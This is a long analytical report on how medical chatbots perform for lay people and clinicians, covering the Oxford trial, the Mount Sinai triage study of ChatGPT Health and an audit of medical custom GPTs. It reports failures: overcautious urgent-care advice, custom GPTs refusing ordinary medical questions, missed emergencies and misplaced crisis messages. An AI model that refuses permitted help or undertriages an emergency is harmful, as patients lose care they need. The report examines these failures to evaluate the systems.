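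Outside medicine, the findings also conflict. *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, a 2024 experiment with difficult questions, compared a permanent disclaimer with highlighting uncertain words and with removing direct answers. The disclaimer best helped people rely on the model when it was right and not when it was wrong, at least on questions from a law school admission test. *Always Check Important Information!* (Henestrosa and Kimmerle, 2025) found no difference between a basic disclaimer and none in how people perceived scientific text. More detailed disclaimers made the text seem more credible, whether they described AI's strengths or its limitations.

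Some of Bickmore's participants reacted similarly. One said that "real companies always have a disclaimer", while another dismissed it as a company covering itself. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) also found that some people took disclaimers as a sign of honesty, but it is weak evidence. Its 52 participants rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 even when there was no disclaimer, so the ratings can't have measured its effect.

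### Warnings that fit the risk

Sharma and colleagues want developers to include a disclaimer in every medical answer, and to adapt it to how serious the case is and how likely the user is to misunderstand. The proposal to adapt disclaimers is more convincing than the proposal to include one every time. Bickmore's participants said they would stop taking a disclaimer seriously if they heard it every time, and Bickmore and colleagues recommend giving warnings only when someone seems to want advice to act on. They cite earlier research in which people paid less attention to warnings on products they knew well. Their own experiment could not test this effect, because each session lasted only an hour.

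Disclaimers also give readers little help in spotting dangerous answers if they appear just as often with safe ones. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* examined this with ten invented eye cases. For DeepSeek R1, how often the answers to a case included disclaimers had almost no linear relation to how often they were potentially harmful.

Denecke and Gabarron recommend naming the danger and the next step instead, such as a possible heart attack and a call to the emergency services. Models already do some of this, as the referrals in Reis's study show. Such specific advice is probably more useful than "I am not a doctor", which most users already know. An overcautious model can urge patients to seek urgent help they don't need, though in Reis's study only 15 of 308 answers to low-urgency queries told the patient to seek help urgently.

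A model must recognise a risk before it can warn about it. If it mistakes a blood clot for a muscle strain, it will probably also omit the urgent warning when the user most needs it. A short, permanent notice beside the chat would appear whether or not the model recognised the risk. Many users will ignore the notice, but developers still have good reason to keep one, even if they train their models to give more specific warnings.

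## What happens when lay people rely on chatbots for medical decisions

A chatbot's answer depends on how well the user describes the problem, and a warning in that answer helps only if the user acts on it. Researchers miss both steps when they give a model prewritten questions and grade its replies. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK that included both steps.

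### The Oxford trial

Doctors wrote ten medical scenarios for the trial. According to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026), one was about a young man with a severe headache after a night out, and another was about a new mother who was constantly breathless and exhausted. Participants had to work out what might be wrong and choose a next step, such as seeing a GP or going to an emergency department. The researchers randomly assigned each participant either to one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any other method. Most of the control group used a search engine.

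Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that when the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models identified the condition about 95% of the time and the right next step just over 56% of the time. People who used the same models identified the condition in less than 35% of cases and the right next step in about 44%. The control group identified the condition in more than 40% of cases, and its lead over chatbot users was statistically significant. Chatbot users did no better than the control group at choosing a next step.

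Adam Mahdi, the study's senior author, concludes that the models have the medical knowledge but people struggle to get useful advice from them. His conclusion fits the results for naming a condition much better than the results for choosing a next step. The models chose the wrong next step in almost 44% of cases even when given the whole scenario, so users who passed on every detail would still often have got bad advice about what to do next.

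The participants were not ill. They had all the details in writing, which should have made their task easier than a real patient's. But a real patient can feel how bad the pain is and has more reason to keep asking questions, so the trial may not predict well how sick people behave.

### What went wrong in the conversations

The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely. According to Nature Asia (2026), they found that participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information, and that the models sometimes produced misleading or incorrect information. Mahdi told Science News that people tend to reveal the facts gradually, and that partial or irrelevant details easily distract the models.

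Two participants received the same scenario, a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain that can kill within hours). Both told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever", and GPT-4o correctly told them to get immediate medical attention. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o told them it might be a migraine and advised rest in a dark, quiet room.

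A doctor would have asked the second person how quickly the pain came on. Bean, the lead author, told Riddle (2026) in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* that doctors learn to ask about symptoms that patients don't realise they should mention. GPT-4o also had some reason to ask, since a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can be signs of something much more serious than a migraine.

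Other participants received the correct diagnosis and ignored it. This is understandable, because the models often mixed good and bad suggestions in the same answer, and participants had no reliable way to tell them apart without the medical knowledge they needed the chatbot to provide.

Thirty conversations are a small sample, but other researchers can study the rest of the trial's 1,800 dialogues. For *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), experts used an adapted version of a scale for doctors to rate the models' communication skills in 12 of the longest dialogues from two scenarios. Half of these came from participants who chose the right next step and half from participants who did not.

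### How 95% becomes 35%

A model can do well on a test and still help few of its users. Suppose 100 people ask about the brain haemorrhage. The model would recognise it 95 times if given the full scenario, but only 60 people mention that the headache began suddenly. The model recognises the haemorrhage in 57 of those 60 conversations and in none of the others. It also lists less serious possibilities, and 35 of the 57 people correctly choose the haemorrhage.

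The 60 and the 57 are invented, but the first and last figures are close to the trial's averages. If the developer improved the model's medical knowledge until it diagnosed every fully described case correctly, 60 people would hear the right diagnosis and about 37 would accept it, two more than before. If the developer instead trained it to ask everyone how the headache began, 95 people would hear the right diagnosis and about 58 would accept it. Scores on a benchmark that supplies the whole scenario at the start would rise only with the first improvement.

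*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between what a patient first says and the information a model needs. Doctors close this gap by taking a history. The paper cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and taking the history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. An exam question includes a finished history, so someone has done much of the diagnostic work before the model starts.

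*AcuityBench* (2026), a test of whether models recognise how urgent a case is, offers some support for this. Models averaged 72% on detailed cases written by clinicians and 61% on Reddit posts by patients, where individual models scored from 37% to 85%. The two sets contain different medical problems, though, so the wording may explain only part of the gap between the averages. Models did even better, at 79%, on lay-language conversations from HealthBench, many of which describe obvious emergencies.

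### Newer models

All three models in the Oxford trial date from 2024. OpenAI told Riddle that the study used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company has since corrected some of the problems. GPT-4o had been available for 21 months when the study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026.

That delay is typical. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) analysed 11,628 publications and found only 84 randomised trials. The model in the median trial was also 21 months old, and 62% of the trials that named a model tested a family its developer no longer updates. Trials of current model families were about as up to date as other kinds of study, so slow research was not the main cause. The researchers suggest designing trials so that a newer model can replace the original partway through.

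Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China has completed a randomised trial on a similar question. Participants read a case and first guessed without help, so that the researchers could measure how much each person improved. According to the registry summary on Syfrah, one group then used the Chinese model DeepSeek and the other used a search engine. The researchers also planned to compare these results with those of the model alone and with doctors' decisions.

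Newer models have more medical knowledge, but the calculation above suggests that users would gain more from chatbots that ask better questions. People may well accept being asked. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 8 of 10 participants preferred a prototype that asked clarifying questions for four turns before answering over one that answered immediately. This small test measured preference and did not establish whether the questions led to better decisions.

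### A triage test of ChatGPT Health

Two weeks after the Oxford trial, *Nature Medicine* published the study of ChatGPT Health that Scott Winters's lawyers cite in their complaint against OpenAI. Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, tested the actual product within weeks of its launch. They wrote the patients' messages themselves instead of having lay people use the chatbot.

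Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes 60 short written cases from 21 medical specialties. Three physicians used guidelines from 56 medical societies to decide how urgent each case was. The team then varied the patient's race and gender, whether someone played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier such as having no insurance. The 16 combinations for each case produced 960 answers in total.

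Public Health Post's *When Health Advice Comes With No Waiting Room* gives ChatGPT Health's accuracy at each of the four levels of care it had to choose from.

| Correct level of care | Answers at the correct level |
|---|---|
| A: stay at home | 35.2% |
| B: see a doctor in the next few weeks | 93% |
| C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours | 76.9% |
| D: go to an emergency department now | 48.4% |

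Most errors at level A were overcautious. According to Healthcare Brew (2026), ChatGPT Health told 64% of level A patients to take steps such as booking an appointment, but sent none to an emergency department. At level D, 51.6% of answers were wrong, and all of these recommended too little care. This error rate made the news.

The 51.6% figure comes from only four of the 60 vignettes. According to the analysis of the published data in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026), these were the only ones with D as the sole acceptable answer. Two described an asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. One vignette in each pair included measurements and the other gave only symptoms and history. With 16 combinations each, the four vignettes produced 64 answers,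 of which 33 were wrong, including 28 about asthma. Mount Sinai says ChatGPT Health did well in textbook emergencies such as stroke, but these evidently don't count towards the 51.6%.

A remark from a friend or relative who played down the symptoms shifted ChatGPT's answers towards less urgent care, with an odds ratio of 11.7, according to Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). Race, gender and barriers to care had no significant effect. Medical Brief misreported the odds ratio as "nearly 12 times more likely", a common mistake. If 10% of answers were not urgent enough without the remark, an odds ratio of 11.7 would raise the share to about 57%, less than six times as many. That would still be a serious fault, since worried people often mention what their family thinks. But other people's opinions don't always sway a chatbot. ChatGPT praised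 Winters for staying at home against the advice of people at his church.

### When the crisis message appeared

ChatGPT Health is also meant to show a message directing users at high risk of suicide to 988, the US suicide and crisis line. The Mount Sinai team found that the message sometimes appeared in lower-risk cases and failed to appear when a patient described a specific plan for self-harm. Girish Nadkarni, the senior author, calls the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk", since a specific plan is a sign of more immediate danger.

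Failing to show the crisis line to someone who needs it is much worse than showing it unnecessarily. A person who doesn't need it loses a few seconds reading the message, so OpenAI could reasonably show it whenever there is any doubt. The pattern may not hold across all conversations about suicide, though, because the 60 vignettes included only three pairs of mental health cases.

A model can recognise a psychiatric emergency even if the product around it fails to show a crisis message. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested models outside their apps. In one version of the test, GPT-4o and GPT-5 chose the highest level of urgency in all 28 answers about emergencies. They did much worse on milder cases. At the second-lowest level of urgency, GPT-4o was right in none of 28 answers and GPT-5 in two. Tests like this can't check the crisis message,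 so researchers have to test it in the product and repeat the test when OpenAI changes the product.

### OpenAI's reply and the replication

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study was a "misleading reflection" of how ChatGPT performs in real situations. In Medical Economics, a spokesperson said that the company had built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, and that it was still improving safety before a wider release. OpenAI released ChatGPT Health more widely five months after the study appeared.

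The objection about follow-up questions is fair. The Mount Sinai prompt required ChatGPT Health to answer with a letter from A to D and a numerical confidence score, to use only the information in the message, and to choose even if it would normally ask a question first. Patients don't write like that, and few would quote laboratory values with reference ranges.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the 60 vignettes through six newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used the original prompt and three variations, some without the answer rules and some with the message rewritten in a patient's words without changing the facts. When the models answered freely, two other AI models converted each answer into a letter. The table shows how often the six models recommended too little care on the four emergency vignettes.

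| Message | Form of answer | Too little care |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Letter | 16.7% |
| Original wording, answer rules removed | Free text | 35.4% |
| Patient's words | Free text | 50.0% |
| Patient's words | Letter | 20.8% |

The measured rate of missed emergencies is three times as high in the third row as in the first, but every free-text answer counted as a miss included advice to see a doctor within a day or two, and many added a condition. For ketoacidosis without measurements, a typical answer was to check glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. The AI judges scored the main recommendation, so they marked this as C. A physician who reviewed two of the answers on these vignettes considered C appropriate and the advice safe.

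Having a model answer with a letter can also make it look worse. For an asthma case that Fraile Navarro and colleagues prepared themselves, GPT-5.2 recommended the emergency department in 4 of 25 letter answers and in all 25 free-text answers. An earlier version of their paper concluded from such results that natural conversation improves triage. They withdrew that general claim after testing the Mount Sinai vignettes, where free text lowered overall accuracy from 81.8% to 78.7%.

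Their reviewer also disputed the label on the asthma cases, in which the patient can still speak in full sentences after four doses from an inhaler. The reviewer did not agree that going to the emergency department immediately was the only right answer. Without the asthma cases, ChatGPT Health would have made 5 errors in 32 answers on emergencies, or 16%.

ChatGPT Health still performed poorly on the asthma vignette with measurements. The six newer models chose the emergency department in all 12 runs of the original prompt, while ChatGPT Health chose a less urgent level of care in 13 of its 16 answers, including its answer to the basic version that the other models received. The format was the same, so it can't explain the difference. According to Mount Sinai, ChatGPT Health identified early signs of respiratory failure in one asthma answer but advised waiting anyway.

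Fraile Navarro and colleagues could not test ChatGPT Health directly because OpenAI did not offer it in Australia, where most of them work. They also did not let the models continue the conversation, although 37% of the free-text answers contained a question for the patient. The share ranged from 17% for Claude Opus to 52% for Gemini 3 Flash. They say the most important missing experiment in the field is a test with follow-up questions and answers scripted in advance.

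*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) instead has a triage tool question a simulated patient. In one set-up, GPT-5.2 runs the tool, plays the patient and judges the result. A simulated patient is cheap and doesn't tire, but it may describe its symptoms in the way that another copy of the same model can most easily interpret. Bean and colleagues concluded that simulated conversations had failed to predict the problems that arose with real people, so a good result with a simulated patient would still need checking with human patients.

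### From error rates to harm

Multiplying the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week by 51.6% gives about 155 million missed emergencies a week, which is plainly impossible, because most of these people are not having an emergency. A more careful estimate would need at least the following quantities:

*extra harm = people with an emergency who ask × (share who delay care after asking − share who would have delayed anyway) × average harm from the delay*

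The Mount Sinai study measures none of them. The researchers chose the four emergencies and gave each of the 16 combinations equal weight, but real emergencies vary widely, and some are far more common than others. They recorded what ChatGPT Health recommended, but a patient may ignore the recommendation, ask again, or collapse and have someone else call an ambulance.

The second share in the formula is the easiest to forget. In the Oxford trial, about 56% of the people who used a chatbot chose the wrong next step, but many of them would probably have made the same mistake with a search engine. Only the difference from the control group measures the chatbots' effect.

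It can be unclear whether a chatbot helps or harms people overall, even when its error rate is known. Suppose 1,000 people with emergencies ask a chatbot, and it wrongly tells 200 of them to wait. As a result, 100 people who would have gone to hospital stay at home. If the chatbot also persuades 150 people to go who would have stayed at home, 50 more people get timely care than without it. If it persuades only 50, then 50 fewer do. These figures are invented, and nobody has published the real ones.

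Researchers could estimate how relying on chatbots affects people's health by linking a random sample of health conversations to the users' later medical records, with consent, and comparing those users with similar people who did not ask a chatbot. OpenAI is unusually well placed to help because many of its users have connected their records. If it had admitted people to ChatGPT Health at random from its waiting list in early 2026 and followed everyone on the list, it could have compared emergency visits and late diagnoses between those who got access early and those still waiting.

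Some researchers have collected parts of this data. For *More than Decision Support* (2026), patients kept a diary in which they shared their chatbot transcripts and summarised what they had discussed with a doctor. Such a diary can show where the chatbot and the doctor disagreed, but not what happened to people who never saw a doctor. Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026), in *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*, compared two triage tools from their employer, Infermedica. One used a fixed questionnaire and the other a conversation, but the same software assessed the symptoms in both. They looked at whether users intended to seek the recommended level of care, but some who intended to may not have done so.

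Studies of chatbot errors have similar gaps. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT gave 94 answers to incomplete descriptions of symptoms. Experts and non-experts both judged only 31% of the answers correct. The review notes that the experiment did not measure how often anyone was misdiagnosed or treated late.

### Evidence of benefit

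The evidence that chatbots help patients is limited because most of it comes from users' own reports. Studies cited in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* found that users value the explanations and believe they understand their symptoms and possible causes better. They may be right, but people can also feel well informed by a wrong answer. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes* found ten studies of symptom assessment and self-care, most of which relied on users' own accounts. The research it covers on whether people follow a chatbot's advice and seek care mainly measured their intentions.

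Researchers have started to test chatbots in ordinary care. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) describes a test of one in a primary care clinic. A feasibility study mainly shows whether a system can work in a setting, so researchers would need a larger trial with a control group to find out whether patients get better or faster treatment.

For now, the main argument that chatbots benefit patients is that they are easy to access. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, encourages patients to use them because many can't easily see or afford a doctor. He told Riddle that the advice is "substantially better than nothing" and better than a relative's. The Oxford trial gives some reason for doubt, since its participants did at least as well with a search engine as with a chatbot, and search engines are also free and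 always available. But the participants had to identify a condition and choose where to go for care, and a chatbot may be more useful for explaining a diagnosis a doctor has already made.

Adam Rodman, a hospital doctor who studies AI at Harvard Medical School, discourages people from using chatbots to decide whether they have an emergency. He recommends using chatbots shortly before or after an appointment, to prepare questions or understand what the doctor said. If a patient then forgets to tell the chatbot about a sudden headache, harm is much less likely because the doctor can still ask about it.

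## Medical chatbots built by third parties in OpenAI's GPT Store

Some people who ask ChatGPT about their health use a version set up by someone outside OpenAI. OpenAI has let users build customised versions, called GPTs, since November 2023, and it opened a public store for them two months later. Thousands of the GPTs in the store deal with medicine. OpenAI now plans to retire custom GPTs. Researchers have already measured how builders described their medical GPTs, how well these handled an exam case and whether the GPTs told users where their data would go.

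### What a custom GPT is

According to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, the builder of a GPT can write instructions, suggest opening questions, upload reference files and switch on tools such as web search. The builder can also add Actions, which connect the GPT to outside services.

Suppose a nurse builds a GPT about asthma. She tells it to explain inhalers in simple words, uploads a clinical guideline and adds an Action that requests appointments at her clinic. A user writes that he wakes up coughing and wants to see someone. ChatGPT reads the nurse's instructions before his message, searches the guideline and decides whether to use the Action. If it does, it picks out the details the clinic's software requires, such as his name and symptoms, and sends them to it.

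The nurse's GPT runs on a model that OpenAI provides, not one she trained. When OpenAI retires that model, it moves the GPT to a similar current one, so answers that she checked in spring may be different by autumn. She can't read users' conversations, so she will learn about a dangerous answer only if somebody tells her. Users can't see the instructions she wrote for the GPT.

### What builders and users agree to

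OpenAI's service terms make the nurse, as the builder, solely responsible for her GPT's output and Actions, but only "as between you and OpenAI". The clause therefore doesn't by itself prevent an injured user from suing OpenAI. The nurse still takes on a heavy responsibility, since she doesn't control the model.

The builder of a GPT must follow OpenAI's usage policies and keep everything she publishes about the GPT "complete, accurate, and not misleading". A GPT that presents itself as a doctor would probably break this rule. OpenAI may promote her GPT to other users, but it warns them that "GPT" in a product's name doesn't mean OpenAI supports or endorses it.

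OpenAI tells users to use only GPTs that they "know and trust", but patients have little to base that trust on beyond a description, a conversation count, perhaps some ratings, and the builder's profile. According to OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs*, a builder with a personal account can verify that profile with billing details or ownership of a website, neither of which proves a medical qualification. Patients can report a GPT they think breaks the rules, and OpenAI can remove it without notice.

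OpenAI says in its terms that none of its services, including GPTs, are intended for diagnosis or treatment. A builder who advertises a GPT for diagnosis is therefore offering it for a use that the terms exclude.

### The medical GPTs in the store

Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026), in *Do No Harm?*, report the largest audit of medical GPTs. They searched the GPT Store for 171 medical keywords between January 20 and 22, 2026, and found 9,245 GPTs, of which 6,233 were related to health care.

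About 86% of the medical GPTs had fewer than 100 conversations, and 91% had no ratings. Only 15 had more than 100,000 conversations, with the highest counts in the millions. One author had published 690 medical GPTs, or 11% of the total, and is unlikely to have tested each one carefully. The 20 most productive authors had published about a quarter of the total. The audit didn't establish who these people were.

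The researchers tested 1,500 GPTs: the 1,000 with the most conversations, 250 chosen at random from the middle and the 250 with the fewest. They say that testing all 6,233 would have taken over a year. But at the rate they give, about 100 prompts every three hours, asking all 6,233 GPTs five questions each would have taken about 39 days.

The "most popular" group also includes GPTs with little use. Only 899 medical GPTs had 200 or more conversations, so about a tenth of the top 1,000 had fewer. The audit does not report separate results for the 15 most used GPTs, although these matter more to patients than thousands of unused ones.

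### How the audit counted policy violations

Ogundoyin and colleagues looked for policy violations by having Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro give each GPT a risk score. They gave Gemini the GPT's name, description and suggested opening questions, together with a policy clause and a scoring guide. The clauses covered health consultations, medical or economic scams, privacy infringement and illegal activity.

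To set the score above which a GPT would count as a violator, the researchers then used k-means clustering, which sorts numbers into a chosen number of groups so that each number is close to its group's average. They asked for two groups, and the boundary, halfway between the two groups' averages, fell at 0.45.

The table shows the share of GPTs above that boundary and the results of a separate accuracy test, in which the GPTs had to answer a medical question.

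| Group | GPTs tested | Above the policy threshold | Accuracy score below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular | 1,000 | 54.3% | 25% |
| Middle | 250 | 48.0% | 22% |
| Least popular | 250 | 33.6% | 30% |

Of the sampled GPTs, 49.8% scored above the threshold. The two groups of scores were well separated, and experts who reviewed GPTs near the boundary mostly agreed with the classification, so the method does distinguish two kinds of description. But k-means would have produced two groups whatever the builders had written, and the boundary depends on the other GPTs in the sample. If most builders toned down their descriptions, the threshold could fall, and GPTs that had passed before could be classified as violators even though their descriptions hadn't changed.

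A bigger problem is that the researchers gave Gemini a policy wording that resembles OpenAI's rule from before 2024. It treats offering to "interpret lab results" as a prohibited health consultation and describes OpenAI's models as not designed to offer medical guidance. The researchers cite OpenAI's privacy policy as their source for the usage policies. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in the month of the audit and suggested using it to summarise blood tests, so a builder could be marked down for offering much the same service. Some of the flagged GPTs probably did break the rules of the time, which barred tailored advice without a licensed professional, but we can't tell from the audit how many.

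The four categories also overlap. The privacy clause covers personalised health advice without qualifications or disclaimers, and the clause on illegal activity covers unlicensed medical advice. A single offer to diagnose a rash could therefore break three rules. This may explain why only 14 of the 747 flagged GPTs had a single violation. Ogundoyin and colleagues treat multiple violations as a sign of greater risk, but they may often be counting the same offence several times.

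The researchers report that human reviewers checked a fifth of Gemini's classifications and agreed with 89.5 to 92% of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.948. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, so it can't be higher than the raw agreement. If these figures describe the same comparison, at least one must be wrong. Most disagreements involved vague or missing descriptions, which suggests that the least popular GPTs may have done best partly because their builders wrote less for Gemini to flag.

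This part of the audit mainly measures how GPTs are advertised. A GPT called "Instant Diagnosis" would score badly even if it refused to diagnose anyone, and a GPT that recommended dangerous doses could pass if its description was modest.

### How accurate the answers were

To test accuracy, the researchers gave each GPT a clinical scenario from the MedQA exam questions and asked the same question five times. Gemini marked the answers from 0 to 1 on five criteria: consistency with the prompt, factual accuracy, completeness, reliability of citations and justification of the conclusion. The final score is the average of the five.

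About a quarter of the GPTs scored 0.8 or less, which Ogundoyin and colleagues describe as low factual accuracy. But an answer would score 0.8 if it got full marks for everything except its citations, or for everything except naming the right disease. These failures have very different consequences for a patient, and the average scores don't distinguish between them.

The researchers found that five GPTs scored zero, the lowest possible mark, because they had refused to answer on the grounds that they couldn't give medical advice. The audit's own version of the policy requires this refusal.

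Using a language model as the judge seems to have been a smaller problem, since people who reviewed the results for 300 GPTs agreed with the automated scoring in 90.5 to 94% of cases. Relying on a single scenario is harder to defend. Asking the same question five times shows whether a GPT is consistent, but not whether it would do well on a different case. An exam question is also a poor test of a GPT for meal planning or dental care, and it includes the complete history that real patients often fail to give.

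The audit's three other measures are less informative. Two compare the answer with the question instead of with the correct answer, so a GPT can score well by repeating the patient's details. The third calculates uncertainty from the probability the model gave to each token. The ChatGPT website doesn't show these probabilities, and the researchers say elsewhere that they worked without them, so it is unclear what they calculated.

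They also didn't ask ordinary ChatGPT the same question, so nobody can tell whether the builders' instructions and files made the answers better, worse or no different.

### What ratings tell users

Among the 1,000 most popular GPTs, the accuracy score was almost uncorrelated with the number of conversations (−0.03), positive reviews (−0.03) and negative reviews (−0.04). Ogundoyin and colleagues conclude that users rarely recognise medical errors.

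These correlations are weak evidence for that, though it may be true. Positive reviews rose almost exactly in line with conversations (a correlation of 0.9999), and negative reviews nearly as closely. The number of reviews therefore mainly reflects how many people used a GPT rather than what they thought of it. The reviewers had also asked their own questions rather than the exam question. Patients can still conclude from the result that a high conversation count is no reason to expect a more accurate answer.

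### Data sent to outside services

Only 170 of the 6,233 medical GPTs had Actions, which can send what a patient types to a company other than OpenAI. OpenAI requires a valid link to a privacy policy for every public Action, but Ogundoyin and colleagues could open a policy for only 73 of them (43%). Of the other 97 GPTs, 62 named no outside website, and 35 had links that were broken or led to something other than a policy. Some links may have worked when the builder published the GPT and failed later, so checking them only at publication isn't enough.

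This is the audit's most convincing finding because it depends on whether a link leads to a privacy policy, not on a language model's judgement. The researchers also report that nearly 70% of the 38 policies they extracted were inadequate, but that figure again relies on Gemini's scores and the 0.45 threshold.

Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps*, found similar problems among GPTs of all kinds. They examined 5,286 GPTs with Actions and the 44,102 pieces of information that those Actions could request. About 35% could include sensitive or identifying data, and only 15% of the corresponding privacy policies fully disclosed this. They studied what the Actions were set up to collect, not what users sent.

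ChatGPT may ask the user to approve a request before sending it to an outside service. OpenAI says it neither audits nor controls what the service then does with the data. Users who have read OpenAI's promises about connected medical records may not realise that those promises offer little protection here.

### The comparison with ten open medical models

The researchers put the same kind of question to ten medical models that anyone can download. These models averaged 0.46 for accuracy, compared with 0.92 for the custom GPTs.

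| Open model | Released | Parameters (billions) | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galactica | November 2022 | 120 | 0.65 |
| ChatDoctor | March 2023 | 7 | 0.20 |
| MedAlpaca | April 2023 | 13 | 0.35 |
| PMC-LLaMA | April 2023 | 7 | 0.47 |
| JMLR | February 2024 | 13 | 0.42 |
| BioMistral | February 2024 | 7 | 0.39 |
| Apollo | March 2024 | 7 | 0.51 |
| Zhongjing | April 2024 | 13 | 0.50 |
| Aloe-Alpha | May 2024 | 8 | 0.59 |
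| MentalHealthChatbot | September 2024 | 7 | 0.48 |

The newest of these models was 16 months old when the audit took place, and nine of the ten are small. The GPTs ran on the models OpenAI offered in early 2026, which were much newer and probably far larger. The gap is therefore weak evidence that open medical models are worse than hosted ones. MedGemma 27B and gpt-oss-120b were available by the time of the audit and would have made a fairer comparison.

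Some of the ten models were also built for other tasks. Zhongjing's developers built it for medical conversations in Chinese, and MentalHealthChatbot is not really meant for exam diagnoses. Galactica, the oldest of the ten but by far the largest, scored best. Meta soon withdrew its public demonstration.

Ogundoyin and colleagues describe the open models as more stable because they scored lower on the measure of uncertainty, but a stable model can still be wrong every time. The data may also contain a copying error, since MedAlpaca and Apollo have different accuracy scores but identical results, to four decimal places, on the other three measures. Neither problem makes the low accuracy scores implausible. ChatDoctor did very badly on a medical exam case, yet people can still download it, and some may choose it because its name sounds reassuring.

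### Store review and removals

OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing the GPT Store*, described a review system that combined human and automated checks. OpenAI's current guidance says only that a GPT "may be checked automatically" before publication. The automated tools include the moderation service that OpenAI also offers to other developers. If a check blocks a GPT, the builder can change it, appeal or keep it for private use.

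In *Custom GPT's under review because of violaions*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, builders suspected that health terms in names and descriptions had triggered warnings. One builder rewrote a GPT's name and description to present it as educational. Another complained that OpenAI had removed GPTs meant to help people with Asperger's communicate, although the GPTs' instructions ruled out medical advice. These are anecdotes, but they show a weakness that automated checks may share with the audit: a builder can improve a GPT's description without changing its answers.

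In September 2024, reporters for Gizmodo's *Porn Generators, Cheating Tools, and ‘Expert’ Medical Advice* tested the review system by sending OpenAI a list of more than 100 GPTs that seemed to break its rules. OpenAI removed the pornography generators, deepfake tools and betting advisers, but it left many medical GPTs in the store and continued to promote some of them on the home page. One of those left, DoctorGPT, had more than 25,000 conversations and promised "evidence-based medical information and advice". A spokesperson told Gizmodo that OpenAI had acted against GPTs that violated its policies. Taken literally, this means the company considered the remaining medical GPTs acceptable, though it may not have finished reviewing them.

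The best evidence on removals comes from Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025), who collected data on 755,297 GPTs over eight months in 2024 for *GPTRACKER*. On September 11, they sent OpenAI a list of 1,804 GPTs that they considered misused. Two weeks later, 1,316 of these were gone, which suggests that OpenAI can act quickly on reports. Five builders then recreated GPTs that OpenAI had removed.

Shen and colleagues left health consultations out of their study because OpenAI's rules on them had become unclear, and they feared wrongly accusing builders. This helps explain why they found misuse in only about 0.3% of GPTs. Ogundoyin and colleagues had to interpret the unclear rules themselves, and they flagged half their sample. They don't report sending the list of flagged chatbots to OpenAI, so their audit can't show how the company would have responded.

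Removing a GPT may also achieve less than it seems to. In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues (2025) judged 782 GPTs for romance, cybersecurity and academic work by their answers to direct requests instead of their descriptions. They found that 58.7% gave at least one answer that broke OpenAI's rules. Most of the violations came from the underlying model, and customisation tended to strengthen its existing behaviour. The researchers didn't test medical GPTs, but the same probably applies to many of them. If OpenAI removed a GPT that interprets blood tests, its users could ask ordinary ChatGPT the same question. Removal would give them some protection from the GPT's hidden instructions and its claim to be a doctor, but their answer would come from much the same model.

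OpenAI's decision to retire custom GPTs will affect far more of them than any of these reports did. People with personal accounts can no longer create or publish GPTs. For GPTs created under ChatGPT Enterprise, one of OpenAI's plans for organisations, the standard retirement date is December 11, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*, the change affects all plans, although details may vary. OpenAI presents the change as a move to plugins, which combine instructions, files and connected apps, rather than as a safety measure. It plans to help builders convert their GPTs to plugins, so instructions that told a GPT to act as a doctor could be carried into a plugin unless the builder or OpenAI removes them.

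## Medical assistants reserved for clinicians

OpenAI asks users of one of its own products to prove they have medical training, but it does not ask this of people who build medical GPTs. OpenEvidence, a US company whose chatbot answers doctors' questions from the medical literature, has a similar rule for its users. Companies that limit a product to professionals rely on them to notice wrong answers.

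### Who gets in, and at what price

Hospitals and other organisations buy ChatGPT for Healthcare for their staff. OpenAI lets the employer decide who gets an account, which leaves the employer to check qualifications. Office staff may also use the product, according to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Healthcare*. Administrators can restrict its clinical search, which answers medical questions with citations, to clinicians.

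American clinicians can also sign up on their own for a free version. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Clinicians*, they must give a National Provider Identifier (NPI), a number that the US government issues to health professionals, and hold a licence that an outside company can verify.

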